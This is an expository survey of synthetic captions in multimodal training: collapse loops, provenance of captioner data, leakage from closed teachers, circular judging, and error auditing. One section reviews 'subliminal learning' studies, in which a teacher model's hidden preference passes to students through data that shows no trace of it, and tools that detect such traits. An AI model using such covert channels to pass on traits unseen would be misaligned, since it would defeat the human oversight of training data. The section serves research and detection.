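Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran the main experiment with both kinds of model. They used the captioner BLIP-2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion (the paper names both 1.4 and 1.5), with 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, and trained for ten generations in three set-ups:

- Each model trains alone. The generator draws pictures for 1,000 fixed human captions and trains on those pairs. In a separate run, the captioner describes 1,000 fixed photographs and trains on its own descriptions.
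- One model trains with a frozen partner, which never changes. An unmodified BLIP-2 writes new captions for the generator's pictures before the generator trains on them. In the reverse case, an unmodified Stable Diffusion draws new pictures for the captioner's text.
- Both models train. Each one learns from the generated pairs before it relabels data for the next generation.

The team scored pictures with FID and captions with BLEU-4, a 0-to-1 score based on how many sequences of one to four words a caption shares with human captions. The table also includes two comparisons that help explain the results.

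| Training for ten generations | Image error (FID, lower is better) | Caption quality (BLEU-4, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on its own latest output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Alone, only on output from the original model | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| With a frozen partner relabelling | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| With output from another frozen model of the same kind mixed in | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Both models training | 312.5 | 0.009 |

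Training both models gave the worst result on each measure. Hu and colleagues explain that without a stable reference, the two models reinforce each other's errors, which resembles the confirmation bias of a network trained on its own labels. A frozen model keeps what it learned from human-made data, no matter how far the other model drifts.

The evidence is stronger for pictures than for captions. Relabelling improved FID by 30 points, well beyond the reported spread of 5 to 8 points. The caption scores were 0.017 and 0.032, with spreads of 0.012 and 0.018, so their ranges overlap. All the caption scores are close to zero, partly because BLIP-2's captions were much longer than COCO's from the start, and BLEU-4 penalises text that isn't worded like the human captions.

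The second row of the table suggests that repeated training caused much of the damage. A generator that trained only on pictures from the original model was just 11 points better than one that trained on its own latest output. With 2,000 steps per generation and eight pictures per step, the generator went through its 1,000 examples 16 times in each generation, or 160 times in total. The captioner made 320 passes. Training that long on so few examples can harm a model even if the examples are real, and the captioner showed signs of overfitting when it trained on COCO's human captions.

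The FIDs are also far above the values of 15 to 40 in the RECAP experiment and similar tests. The team calculated its image measures on groups of 200 pictures, and samples that small inflate FID, so the scores are mainly useful for comparisons within this experiment.

Simply changing the caption may account for part of the benefit of relabelling. Putting a "#" in front of every original caption lowered the generator's FID from 253.2 to 245.2, about a quarter of the improvement from relabelling. Adding "A bright image of" lowered it to 238.9, nearly half of the improvement. Hu and colleagues suggest that a changed caption lets the model learn the generated pictures without overwriting what it knows about real pictures with the original caption. The frozen captioner did better than these fixed prefixes, presumably because its text also described each picture.

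Mixing in pictures from another generator, Flux.1, worked even better. Flux.1 is newer than Stable Diffusion, so the quality of its pictures may have helped, not just their variety. But mixing two early versions of Stable Diffusion also lowered the FID to 207.3, so quality doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### More varied captions and higher CLIP scores

Text-only models usually become more repetitive as they collapse, but BLIP-2's captions became more varied. By the tenth generation, its captions for the test images used about 200 more distinct tokens than those of a BLIP-2 trained on human captions. The variance of the captions' CLIP vectors also rose steadily. The generator's pictures became less varied, and the variance of their vectors fell four times as fast as when the generator trained on COCO's real pictures.

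Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the images. Describing many different pictures pushes a captioner towards varied text, while a language model that trains on its own writing has no outside source of variety. In the captioner's solo run, the photographs were real and never changed, so they continued to provide that variety.

The captions became more varied but less grammatically coherent, and the captioner's next-word predictions became much less certain. A larger vocabulary can contain many badly chosen words, so it doesn't show that rare names survived. The contrast with text-only collapse is also incomplete, since Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations of their language model wrote some passages that the original would almost never have produced.

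The generator's CLIP score was misleading too, since it kept rising as picture quality fell. The pictures lost background objects and fine details that the captions did not mention, so they contained less that didn't match the text. For example, a bare picture of a cat on a car can fit the test prompt "a cat is sitting on top of a vehicle" as well as a picture that also shows a busy street.

The captioner's CLIP score rose until the third generation and then declined. CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones but is less sensitive to grammar, peaked in the fifth. A few generations of training might therefore improve the match between text and images before later ones undo the gain.

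### Changes in the people shown

The generator also tended to draw more women over the ten generations, even for occupations in which the original model already drew mostly women. Hu and colleagues measured this by running a classifier on 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, generated after training. They had removed captions that mentioned gender, so an imbalance in the captions doesn't explain the shift well.

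The colours had also become more saturated, and the team suspected that the model associated vivid colours with women. To test this, they reduced the saturation of each generation's pictures before training on them. For most occupations, the share of women then moved back towards its original level. This is good evidence that saturation affects the measured shift, but the gender classifier, as well as the generator, may have associated vivid colours with women.

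If the explanation is right, a change in the pictures' colour led to a change in who appears in them, although no caption mentioned either. Checking the captions for gendered words would not have revealed the second change.

Demographic drift can also happen without any training. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had a captioner describe a picture and a generator draw a new one from the description, then repeated this for several rounds. The people in the pictures came to look younger, and in pictures of emotions more of them also looked female. The captioner was instructed to describe only the person's activity or emotion, so its descriptions probably often left out age and gender, and the generator had to fill them in each time.

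*Saying the Unsaid* (2025) uses the same kind of loop, like a game of telephone, to find out which concepts a system links most strongly. It proposes that captioners tend to mention concepts that usually go together, even when one is missing from the picture, and that generators tend to draw them. Repeating the exchange amplifies both tendencies. Training on the resulting captions and images could pass these links on to the next model, but neither study tested this.

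### How closely real pipelines resemble these loops

Ordinary recaptioning most resembles the run in which BLIP-2 described real photographs, because in both cases only the text is generated. A captioner can omit the name of a rare bird, but the photograph remains, and a better captioner or a person can still identify the bird later. When generated images replace the photographs, the bird itself can disappear from the data.

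Real pipelines also tend to run the loop only once. Qwen3-VL captioned the images for i1 but did not then train on i1's pictures, so it was effectively a frozen partner. Z-Image's captioner is trained in repeated rounds, but experts correct its rejected captions between rounds. The datasets are also much larger than 1,000 examples, and developers add new images and switch to newer captioners over time. Hu and colleagues' numbers are therefore weak evidence of how fast a commercial system would deteriorate, if it did at all.

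Xie and Hu's review, published in August 2026, recommends keeping real data in every round, limiting the share of generated data and holding one model fixed. It suggests that generated data could make up 60% to 90% for low-risk creative uses, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and 10% or less for safety-critical reasoning, but cites no experiment for these figures. DALL-E 3 used 95% generated captions and i1 nearly 100%, but the images were mostly real and the captions came from one round of labelling, so limits for repeated training don't apply directly to them.

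The review also says that repeatedly training multimodal models on generated data makes their output less diverse and weakens the match between text and images. It cites Hu and colleagues as part of its evidence, but their results were more mixed. Captions became more varied, and CLIP scores, which measure how well text and images match, rose either at first or throughout. Xie and Hu found no systematic study of collapse in speech models, even though Whisper large-v3 was trained mostly on transcripts generated by its predecessor.

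A slower loop forms when people publish generated text and pictures on the web and developers later collect them as training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such text is, using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The study combined two AI detectors and corrected for their errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. About 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

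The increase was largest on sites that few others link to. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected group. Small sites are a plausible source of photographs labelled with unusual names, such as a rabbit breeder's pictures of particular breeds. A breeder who uses AI to polish a page can still supply those names, so AI text would not necessarily remove them.

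These figures cover the main text of web pages, not images or alt text, so they don't show how many of the image-caption pairs that developers collect are machine-made. The share matters because many pipelines keep some original web text for its human style and names. If website owners use captioning models to write their alt text, that original text will have the same habits and omissions as the generated captions. Developers can avoid most of this by using text collected before 2022, but it won't contain the names of anything newer.

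## Why do generated labels make it harder to know what a model learned?

A model trained on generated captions learns from its images and, indirectly, from everything that shaped the captions. That includes the captioner's image encoder and language model, the data used to train both, the prompt and any filter. Explaining a behavior of the trained model may require examining all of these, and companies keep some of them secret. Reading the captions gives only part of the explanation, because a model can learn things from images that the captions never mention. In some experiments, a model even picked up a preference from another model's output when no reader could have found that preference in the output.

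### One captioner's family tree

Li and colleagues described in detail how they generated captions for the 1.3 billion web images in Recap-DataComp-1B, which makes the dataset a good case to trace.

| Part | What it did | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-1B | Supplied the images | The web, after filtering that used CLIP scores |
| CLIP image encoder | Turned each image into vectors | OpenAI, which trained it on web pairs |
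| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Wrote the captions | Meta |
| 558,000 image-text pairs | Trained the layers between the encoder and Llama 3 | Web images with captions by BLIP |
| 665,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5 | Taught the captioner to answer requests about images | Human labels and text by GPT-4 |
| HQ-Edit, an image-editing dataset | Improved the captions further | GPT-4V and DALL-E 3 |

The team trained its captioner on three datasets, each partly produced by models. GPT-4 wrote the conversations, descriptions and reasoning tasks in the LLaVA data from human-written captions and lists of objects, without receiving the images. OpenAI and Meta published the weights of CLIP and Llama 3 but not their training data, so outside researchers cannot trace the data's origins beyond those two models.

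Li and colleagues wanted to give researchers an open version of a method that closed systems such as DALL-E 3 had used. But DALL-E 3 was trained on captions from OpenAI's unreleased captioner, so patterns in that captioner's output may have reached the open captions through DALL-E 3's pictures in HQ-Edit. The effect could be tiny, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure it.

A caption's wording sometimes hints at which training data shaped it. One of the team's published examples, for the photograph of the Café Van Gogh, begins "The first image shows", although the captioner received only one image. The phrase plausibly comes from HQ-Edit, an editing dataset that pairs each picture with an edited version. Most habits of wording are harder to trace. Another caption describes a Florida beach as bustling, with vibrant water and a lively atmosphere. That tone could come from GPT-4's descriptions,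 from Llama 3, from the prompt (which asked the captioner to "be as descriptive as possible") or from the scene itself.

The frozen CLIP encoder also limits what the captions can contain. The captioner always chose the most probable next token, so each caption is a fixed function of CLIP's output:

$$t = g(F(i))$$

If $F(i)$ is the same for two pictures, their captions are the same too, however well Llama 3's training data covered the difference between them. A new CLIP model trained on these captions can therefore miss the same differences as the old one, even though Llama 3 wrote the captions. But the new model's image encoder trains directly on the pictures, so it may still learn to tell them apart without learning what to call them.

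Experiments could separate these causes, but they would take a lot of compute. If the encoder, the language model, the three training sets and the prompt each had one alternative, testing every combination would require $2^6 = 64$ captioners, with a new student trained on the output of each.

The finished model may not show that a captioner was involved. *TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) used captions to improve ordinary image classifiers. A captioner called CoCa described the ImageNet training images, the language model Qwen3 reduced each description to keywords, and a frozen text encoder turned the keywords into vectors. During training, the classifier had to predict these vectors as well as the human labels. The team then removed the part that predicted the vectors, leaving a standard classifier with no text component. The classifiers usually gained 0.6 to 1.5 percentage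 points in accuracy, and one gained 2.7.

Nauen and colleagues are only partly right that their method needs no multimodal teacher and so reduces the risk of test images leaking in from huge web datasets. Their text encoder was trained on text alone, but CoCa, which wrote the captions, was trained on images and text.

### Closed teachers and test scores

When the teacher is a closed model, outsiders can't tell why a student scores well on a benchmark. Cho and colleagues argue that the student's developers may have found a better method, or the teacher may have trained on the benchmark's questions or on private data resembling them. A closed teacher can also hide gaps in public training data by filling them with knowledge from the teacher's own data, so researchers may underestimate how much data they would need to train such a model from scratch.

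A small leak would be enough to confuse comparisons. Suppose a student would answer a share $a$ of the test questions correctly by itself, and the teacher's labels give away the answers to a share $\ell$, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. The student's score then rises by

$$\ell(1-a)$$

With $a = 70\%$ and $\ell = 5\%$, the gain is 1.5 percentage points, as large as many published improvements from new methods. These values are illustrative, since Cho and colleagues did not measure a leak in any particular teacher.

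This is why the PerceptionLM team generated training examples only with open models and excluded every existing dataset with labels from proprietary models. A 90-billion-parameter Llama 3 vision model captioned the photographs. For documents, a text-only Llama wrote questions and answers from the words that text-recognition software had extracted. For videos, an early version of PerceptionLM wrote some of the captions that later versions trained on. The team released the data, code and models.

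PerceptionLM performed about as well as the best open-weight models of its size, such as InternVL2.5, across 40 image and video benchmarks. This shows that developers can reach such scores without a closed teacher, but we can't tell from it whether leaked answers raised the other models' scores.

Openness also let the team measure what the generated data contributed, which no outsider could do with a closed teacher's private data. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.5 on a group of benchmarks without the generated data and 54.3 with it, though some of that gain may come from more training. Adding the team's own human-labelled video data raised the average to 61.2.

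This solution is limited, however, because Meta published the weights of the Llama vision model but not its training data. Other researchers can reproduce the model's captions, but they cannot check whether it had seen the test questions and passed information about them to the student model through those captions.

Even a full list of the student's training data does not show where an ability came from. On questions about infographics, the 8-billion-parameter student, PerceptionLM, scored 80.9, while the 90-billion-parameter model that captioned its images scored 67.2. The captions alone are unlikely to explain the student's higher score. PerceptionLM also trained on extracted text and on human-labelled questions from the same infographic dataset. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the captioner scored higher, with 60.3 to PerceptionLM's 46.1.

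Data described as "human-annotated" can also include model-written answers. In the team's 2.4 million fine-grained video questions, people wrote 82.2% of the training answers from scratch, and a model wrote the other 17.8%, which people then accepted. Annotators may accept a plausible answer without noticing the model's errors in it.

### What a keyword search misses

People often search captions to find out what a dataset contains or to remove pictures of something, but a search can find only what the captions name. In the earlier street example, 30 of 100 photographs showed a stop sign, and six captions mentioned one. A search for "stop sign" would therefore give a share of 6% instead of 30%. If a developer deleted the six matching photographs, a generator could still learn to draw stop signs from the other 24.

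A model can also learn to recognise something whose name is missing from its training captions. In the ALIP experiment, the model trained on generated captions could distinguish most classes although it lacked their names. So a search for "Western Kingbird" in the generated captions could return no results even if the model has learned to tell kingbirds from other birds.

Invented names cause the opposite problem. In the example with 900 common and 100 rare birds, 130 captions used the rare bird's name, so someone counting captions would overestimate the number of rare birds by 30. But only 40 of those captions belong to rare birds, and a search for the name would miss the other 60 rare birds. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner both invented and omitted species, so a species count based on its captions could include false matches and miss real ones.

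Statistics about vocabulary can also give false reassurance. Li and colleagues say that their new captions have a considerably richer vocabulary because they contain 82.86% of the words in the old and new captions combined. But the new captions average 49.43 words or tokens and the old ones 10.22, and

$$\frac{49.43}{49.43 + 10.22} \approx 82.87\%$$

The two percentages are nearly identical, so the figure almost certainly measures how much longer the new captions are. A dataset could reach the same figure by repeating "white" and "background" many times. Finding out which concepts disappeared would require counting the distinct words in each set, especially the names that appear only in the old one.

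Searching both the original text and the generated captions would find the kingbird. It would still miss anything that neither mentions, which may include most of the stop signs in the background of street scenes.

### When related models write the captions and mark the results

An evaluation is circular when the judge has the same biases or blind spots as the models that wrote the training labels. If a captioner mislabels kingbirds as goldfinches, a generator trained on its captions may draw kingbirds when prompted for a goldfinch. A judge that makes the same mistake would mark these pictures as correct.

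The work of Li and colleagues relied on CLIP at four stages. CLIP scores helped to select the images, a CLIP encoder processed them for the captioner, another CLIP model encoded the prompts for the image generators the team trained, and CLIP scored the generated pictures. The team also scored the pictures with Recap-CLIP, its own model trained partly on the new captions. The table compares a generator trained only on web text with one trained only on generated captions.

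| Prompts | Scoring model | Web text | Generated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions from COCO | OpenAI's CLIP | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| Captions by the team's captioner | OpenAI's CLIP | 29.3 | 32.5 |
| Captions by the team's captioner | Recap-CLIP | 19.9 | 28.3 |

The advantage of generated captions grows as the evaluation relies more on the captioner that wrote them. It is 0.3 points when people wrote the prompts, about 3 when the same captioner wrote them, and 8.4 when the scoring model, Recap-CLIP, was also trained on that captioner's text. Part of this increase may be legitimate, because the captioner's prompts are longer and Recap-CLIP accepts longer texts than OpenAI's CLIP, so it can check details that the older model cuts off. The scores don't distinguish this benefit from a preference for familiar wording.

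GPT-4V rated the new captions higher than the web text, but its rating is not independent either, because GPT-4 and GPT-4V both helped produce the captioner's training data.

DALL-E 3's evaluation has a similar structure. CLIP supplied the captioner's representation of each image and later scored the generators trained on the captions. GPT-4 rewrote the DrawBench prompts, and a version of GPT-4 with vision judged the resulting pictures. Betker and colleagues noticed that this judge did no better than chance on some tasks, particularly counting. If a judge accepts half of all pictures at random, generators that count correctly 90% and 30% of the time will both score about 50%.

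The team therefore also had people compare the DrawBench pictures. The human raters also ranked DALL-E 3 first, so the main conclusion does not depend on using a model as the judge. But they put Stable Diffusion XL second, ahead of DALL-E 2 (a rating of −34.0 against −79.3, where higher is better), while the automatic judge had scored DALL-E 2 slightly higher.

Adding more automatic judges helps only if their errors differ, since judges that agree may just share a bias. Agarwal and colleagues tested five of them, including the CLIP score, on changes that should not affect how well a caption fits. Flipping the pictures upside down raised the typical score by about 6% to 8% with all five, and moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised it by 7% to 9%. Human annotators checked 480 such pairs, including some with altered wording, and found both versions acceptable in 97.3%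 of them. When two captioning systems were only 0.7% apart, harmless changes reversed their ranking in up to about 37% of cases.

All five also gave their highest scores when the main object filled 50% to 70% of the measured space. A developer who keeps only high-scoring pairs could end up favouring pictures with large objects, and that preference would not appear in any caption.

A model doesn't always benefit when its judge comes from the same model family. A Llama model wrote training questions for PerceptionLM and also graded its answers on a test with videos from smart glasses, but PerceptionLM scored 46.2 on that test and GPT-4o scored 63.7. On fine-grained video questions held out from the PerceptionLM team's own collection, PerceptionLM scored 67.7 and GPT-4o scored 61.2. Where the test came from seems to have mattered more here than where the judge came from, although the smart-glasses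 questions also required more general knowledge.

### Traits that leave no trace in the text

Even a careful reading of the captions may not reveal everything a student model learns from them. Cloud, Le and colleagues found an example of this in language models, which they call subliminal learning and reported in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a language model a preference, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although its training data contained no words.

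The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a simple geometric account. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$ the teacher's weights after it acquired the preference, where $\Delta$ has length 1. If training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

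$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta \cdot \Delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ has length 0.1, and the cosine between $\delta$ and $\Delta$ is 0.2. The change is $0.01 - 0.04 = -0.03$, so the student has moved slightly closer to the teacher, and this can strengthen the preference too. The argument shows how the transfer can happen, but it doesn't prove that $\delta$ must point the right way. In a student with different starting weights, the same direction would have no particular connection with owls.

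*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation. The teacher's preference changes its numbers in an almost arbitrary way, and only a model with nearly the same internal structure can link those changes to the preference. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect.

The disturbance may be simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a single direction in the teacher's internal activity that corresponded to the preference. Removing this direction while the teacher generated numbers left students with almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had its instruction. Adding the direction to a model without the instruction produced data that transferred the preference.

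Hatami and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in vision-language models. They fine-tuned one teacher to choose a particular animal whenever it compared two pictures, and a control teacher to choose it exactly half the time. Both teachers then counted the coloured shapes in a set of pictures and wrote eight numbers for each picture from a range set by the count. For four shapes, the range was 25 to 49. The team kept only pictures for which both teachers had followed the rules, and trained one student, a fresh copy of the base model, on each teacher's numbers. The two students' training data therefore contained the same pictures and differed only in the valid numbers paired with them.

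In the test, each student chose among pictures of six animals. The largest effect across all the animals, four models and two ways of generating the numbers was for pandas in a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The control student picked the panda 30.5% of the time and the other student 40.4%. Many effects were much smaller. With the same model and animal, choosing the numbers by random sampling instead of always taking the most probable ones cut the difference from 9.9 points to 1.6.

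The panda effect grew from 3.2 points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000, but the larger sets also meant more training steps. In some other settings, more data did not strengthen the transfer. Preferences for facial features such as beards or headwear transferred by only 1.3 to 3.5 points in the main test, and most of those results are compatible with no effect.

The students also picked up some of the teacher's wording. Hatami and colleagues had the models explain their choices and removed the names of the animals. When all the models had picked the same picture, the teacher's own student scored 14.5 out of 100 for words shared with the teacher, and the control scored 8.8. This may be the more relevant result for recaptioning, because wording is what a captioner produces.

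In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect carries over to an image generator. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL on number sequences, without any pictures, then used each copy to encode prompts for Qwen-Image, a generator that normally uses the original Qwen3-VL. When the copy had been trained by a teacher model that preferred cats, the share of cats in images for the prompt "My favorite cute creature" rose by 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 14.6). Preferences for colours and art styles barely showed in the pictures.

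The pictures mostly reflected the teacher's topic, cats, rather than its attitude toward them. Students of a teacher instructed to hate cats also made the generator draw more cats, by 7.8 points for prompts about loved animals and 15.1 points for prompts about hated ones. For students of the cat-loving teacher, the increases were 16.5 and 25.2 points.

In ordinary recaptioning, the teacher and student often don't meet the condition of sharing a base model. Li and colleagues, for example, used a captioner that combined Llama 3 with a CLIP image encoder, and trained new CLIP models on its captions. The risk is more plausible when a vision-language model captions data for its own next version, or when developers build the student from parts of the teacher, as with Distil-Whisper. Even then, rewriting the captions with an unrelated model would probably disrupt the signal, as paraphrasing did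 in the text experiments.

Both image-related studies used numbers to carry the hidden signal. Captions have obvious content, which might drown out a hidden signal or give it more room. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. As its title says, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Both image-related studies used LoRA, and in one of Hatami and colleagues' models it trained about 0.4% of the weights. If that is right, hidden transfer is a much smaller risk than visible caption errors for a student model all of whose weights are trained on generated captions.

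### Can tools that look inside the model find the answer?

If researchers can't tell from the data or the test scores what a model learned, they can examine the model itself. To find out what a unit in the network responds to, they can collect the images that activate it most and have a captioner describe what those images have in common. They then use the description as the name of the concept.

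The captioner's vocabulary limits this method. If a unit responded to kingbirds and no other bird, but the captioner described them all as "small gray and yellow bird", the unit's label would be too broad. If the same captioner had also written the student's training captions, the label would match those captions, which could be mistaken for evidence that the student had learned the broader concept. Researchers could check this by having an unrelated captioner, or people who know birds, label the same units.

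The nearest measurement comes from a tool that uses a fixed list of words instead of a captioner. Amjith and colleagues tried to identify a student's hidden trait from the change in its weights. For each word $w$, they found the direction $\hat{\tau}_w$ that represents it in the base model, and calculated how strongly the weight changes $\Delta W_m$ write along that direction:

$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat{\tau}_w^{\top} \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

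The tool's prediction is the word with the highest score. Among 12,688 English words, the true trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. The tool also identified colours, even though they had hardly affected the generated pictures. So a good tool can reveal a trait that is invisible in both the training data and the output.

The word list influenced the misses. "Kitten" came first for all the cat students, and "turquoise" for one teal student. The team had to add phrases such as "stained glass" before the tool could find them. A trait with no suitable entry would get the nearest available name, much as the kingbird unit would.

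The tool ranks some word first even for a student that has no trait. To tell real traits from noise, the team trained ten neutral students and measured how unusual each top score was compared with theirs. With that control, the scores separated students with and without a trait almost perfectly. By analogy, concept labels from a captioner need a similar check, because a captioner will describe any set of images, including a random one. The word-list experiment did not involve captioners or students trained on captions.

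### Where generated captions are easier to trace

In other ways, generated captions are easier to investigate than web text. Millions of people wrote the alt text in a large dataset, and nobody can ask them all why they mentioned one thing and left out another. A generated caption usually comes from a single model, and if the developer keeps records, a researcher can look up the model, prompt and settings that produced it.

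Researchers with the same images and weights can also rerun the captioning model. Li and colleagues reported the exact prompt, capped each caption at 128 tokens and used no random sampling, so a repeat should produce nearly the same text. It would be more useful to change one word of the prompt and compare the two sets of captions, which isn't possible with captions collected from the web.

This advantage depends on what the developer keeps and publishes. Nobody outside OpenAI can regenerate the captions behind DALL-E 3, and a company can change or withdraw a closed model that others have used to write captions. No one can exactly reproduce captions written with random sampling, like those for OpenVision 2, unless the developer saved the random seed. Tagging each caption with its source, as Nucleus-Image does, takes little effort and makes later tracing possible.

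Web text also has unknown origins, and some of it is now machine-generated. If a website owner used a captioning model to write alt text, a researcher who finds it later will usually have no record of the model or the prompt.

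## How can errors from a labelling model be found and limited?

The most direct way to find a captioner's errors is to have people compare a random sample of its captions with the images. Other tests use another model to search for errors, or measure whether the errors affect the student model. Remedies range from keeping some of the original text to rewriting each caption before training, and several add errors of their own.

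### Checking a sample by hand

Suppose people check 1,000 randomly chosen captions and find an error in 170. The estimated error rate is 17%, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{1000}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points either way. The margin is practically the same for a dataset of a million captions as for a billion, so even the largest datasets are cheap to audit in this way.

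The same sample reveals little about rare concepts. If ten of the captions name a particular bird and all ten are right, the captioner could still be unreliable, because one that gets the name wrong 26% of the time would get all ten right about one time in twenty. A name that occurs once in 10,000 captions probably won't be in the sample at all.

Rare concepts, such as bird species, and sensitive ones, such as race and crime, need their own samples of perhaps a few hundred examples each. Checking captions that use a word shows how often the captioner applies it wrongly. To measure how often the captioner omits a concept, the developer also needs images known to show it, selected using something other than the generated captions, such as the original text.

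The margin of error doesn't cover mistakes by the people checking. For their benchmark of captioners' errors, Saito and colleagues gave annotators a trial on 100 images, kept only the reliable ones and rechecked their work after about every 200 images. The researchers also reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators had marked as wrong. Even so, about 3% of the labels were wrong, which is too many to reliably rank two captioners with error rates of 6% and 7%.

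Chandrasegaran and colleagues chose the captioner for their 100-million-image collection using 1,520 images with reference captions. Only 160 of the captions were long, and an error rate of 17% measured on 160 captions has a margin of error of almost six percentage points. People wrote the reference captions by refining a model's drafts, which saves time but makes it easier to overlook what the model left out.

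### Swapping the captioner

An audit counts errors but doesn't show whether they affect the student. To test that, a developer can caption the same images with a different captioner, train an otherwise identical student on the new captions, and compare the two students. If they differ by more than two students trained on the same captions would, the captions caused the difference.

The test does not show which property of the captions caused a difference between the students. The five captioners that Zeng and colleagues compared, for example, differed in caption length as well as quality. The test also misses errors that the captioners share. If two captioners both call kingbirds goldfinches, the students trained on their captions will both draw the wrong bird, and the comparison will show no difference.

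The choice of test prompts matters too. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open image dataset, reports a swap test on ImageNet with the captioners BLIP2, CogVLM2, Florence2 and ShareGPT4V. The team trained one generator on each captioner's text and a fifth on an equal mixture. The mixture gave the most robust match between pictures and prompts. ShareGPT4V's long captions lowered FID faster, but the generator trained only on them did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. However, the test prompts came from all four captioners, so only the generator trained on the mixture had seen every style in the test.

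A captioner's style can be obvious in its text but hard to detect in images generated from that text. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), a text classifier identified which model had written a caption with 99.7% accuracy, but an image classifier failed at the same task using pictures that a single generator had produced from those captions. That generator had not trained on each captioner's text, so this was not a swap test, and students trained on different captioners could still differ.

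### How well automatic detectors work

People cannot check a billion captions, so developers use models to look for hallucinations. Saito and colleagues gave about 20 models the same ranking test as GPT-5-mini. The table shows how often five of them scored a true sentence above a false one (chance is 50%).

| Detector | Share-Captioner's sentences | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini 3 Pro's | Average for eight captioners |
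|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 53.5% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 81.9% | 65.5% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 79.8% |

BLIP, whose filter improved web captions in 2022, is barely better than guessing on these sentences. The best detectors, like GPT-5-mini, do much worse on captions from the newest captioners.

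A detector with a ranking accuracy of 70% is not much use for deleting individual sentences. It would catch roughly 65% of false sentences and wrongly flag roughly 35% of true ones. At GPT-5's error rate, 1,000 sentences would contain 65 false ones. The detector would remove 42 of these along with 327 true sentences. This would lower the error rate from 6.5% to 3.6% but delete more than a third of the text.

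Detectors are also worse at judging their own captions. The 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 ranked 80.8% of Share-Captioner's sentences correctly but only 59.9% of its own, while GPT-5-mini ranked 73.0% of Llama 4's sentences correctly. It is therefore better to use a detector from a different model family than the captioner, although errors in Gemini 3 Pro's captions are hard for every detector to identify.

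Some errors are harder to catch than others. Detectors did poorly on wrong counts and on which way something is facing. GPT-4o and Llama 4, the two detectors examined for position effects, also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were true, even though they received each sentence by itself.

Finding the wrong words within a sentence is harder still. Saito and colleagues told models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it. Even for the best model, only 24.2% of the marked passages overlapped enough with those people had marked. This limits any method that corrects captions instead of discarding them.

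Combining detectors helps a little. Averaging the scores of GPT-5-mini and the smaller Llama 4 raised accuracy on GPT-4o's sentences from 69.7% to 73.9%. The averaged scores reached only 57.9% accuracy on Gemini 3 Pro's sentences.

Detectors are more useful when a developer can discard most of the captions. Keeping only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama 4 scored highest reduced the share of false ones from 8.2% to 5.0%. The team also generated 5 million captions with Qwen2, selected about 1 million with Qwen3-VL, and fine-tuned a CLIP model on them. In three of four retrieval tests, the resulting model beat one trained on randomly selected captions by 1.3 to 2.4 points, and in the fourth it was 0.6 points behind. The experiment doesn't show whether training on all 5 million would have been better.

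General models can be poor at detecting caption errors in specialised images. In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026), a baseline that never reported a hallucination scored 43.0 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Two small general models did worse, at 41.5 and 39.8, and an 8-billion-parameter one reached only 49.8. The paper reports that fine-tuning small models on aerial captions made them effective detectors.

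### Using more than one source of text

Keeping some of the original web text is the easiest remedy, and the CLIP experiments are strong evidence that it preserves names. However, it also keeps the errors in that text.

*Nucleus-Image* describes a way to use partly reliable web text. When an image and its text have a moderate CLIP-based match score, from 0.30 to 0.65, a captioner receives both and writes an improved caption. The developers treat the web text as context that may contain a correct name rather than as ground truth.

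Using several captioners can dilute systematic errors. If one of four captioners calls every kingbird a goldfinch and the other three get it right, three quarters of the kingbird captions will have the correct name, provided each captioner labels an equal share. This works only if the captioners make different mistakes. Models that share an image encoder or training data may make the same ones, and taking five captions from one captioner varies the wording but is unlikely to produce a name the captioner never learned. The method need not take much more computation, since each image still needs only one caption, from a captioner chosen at random.

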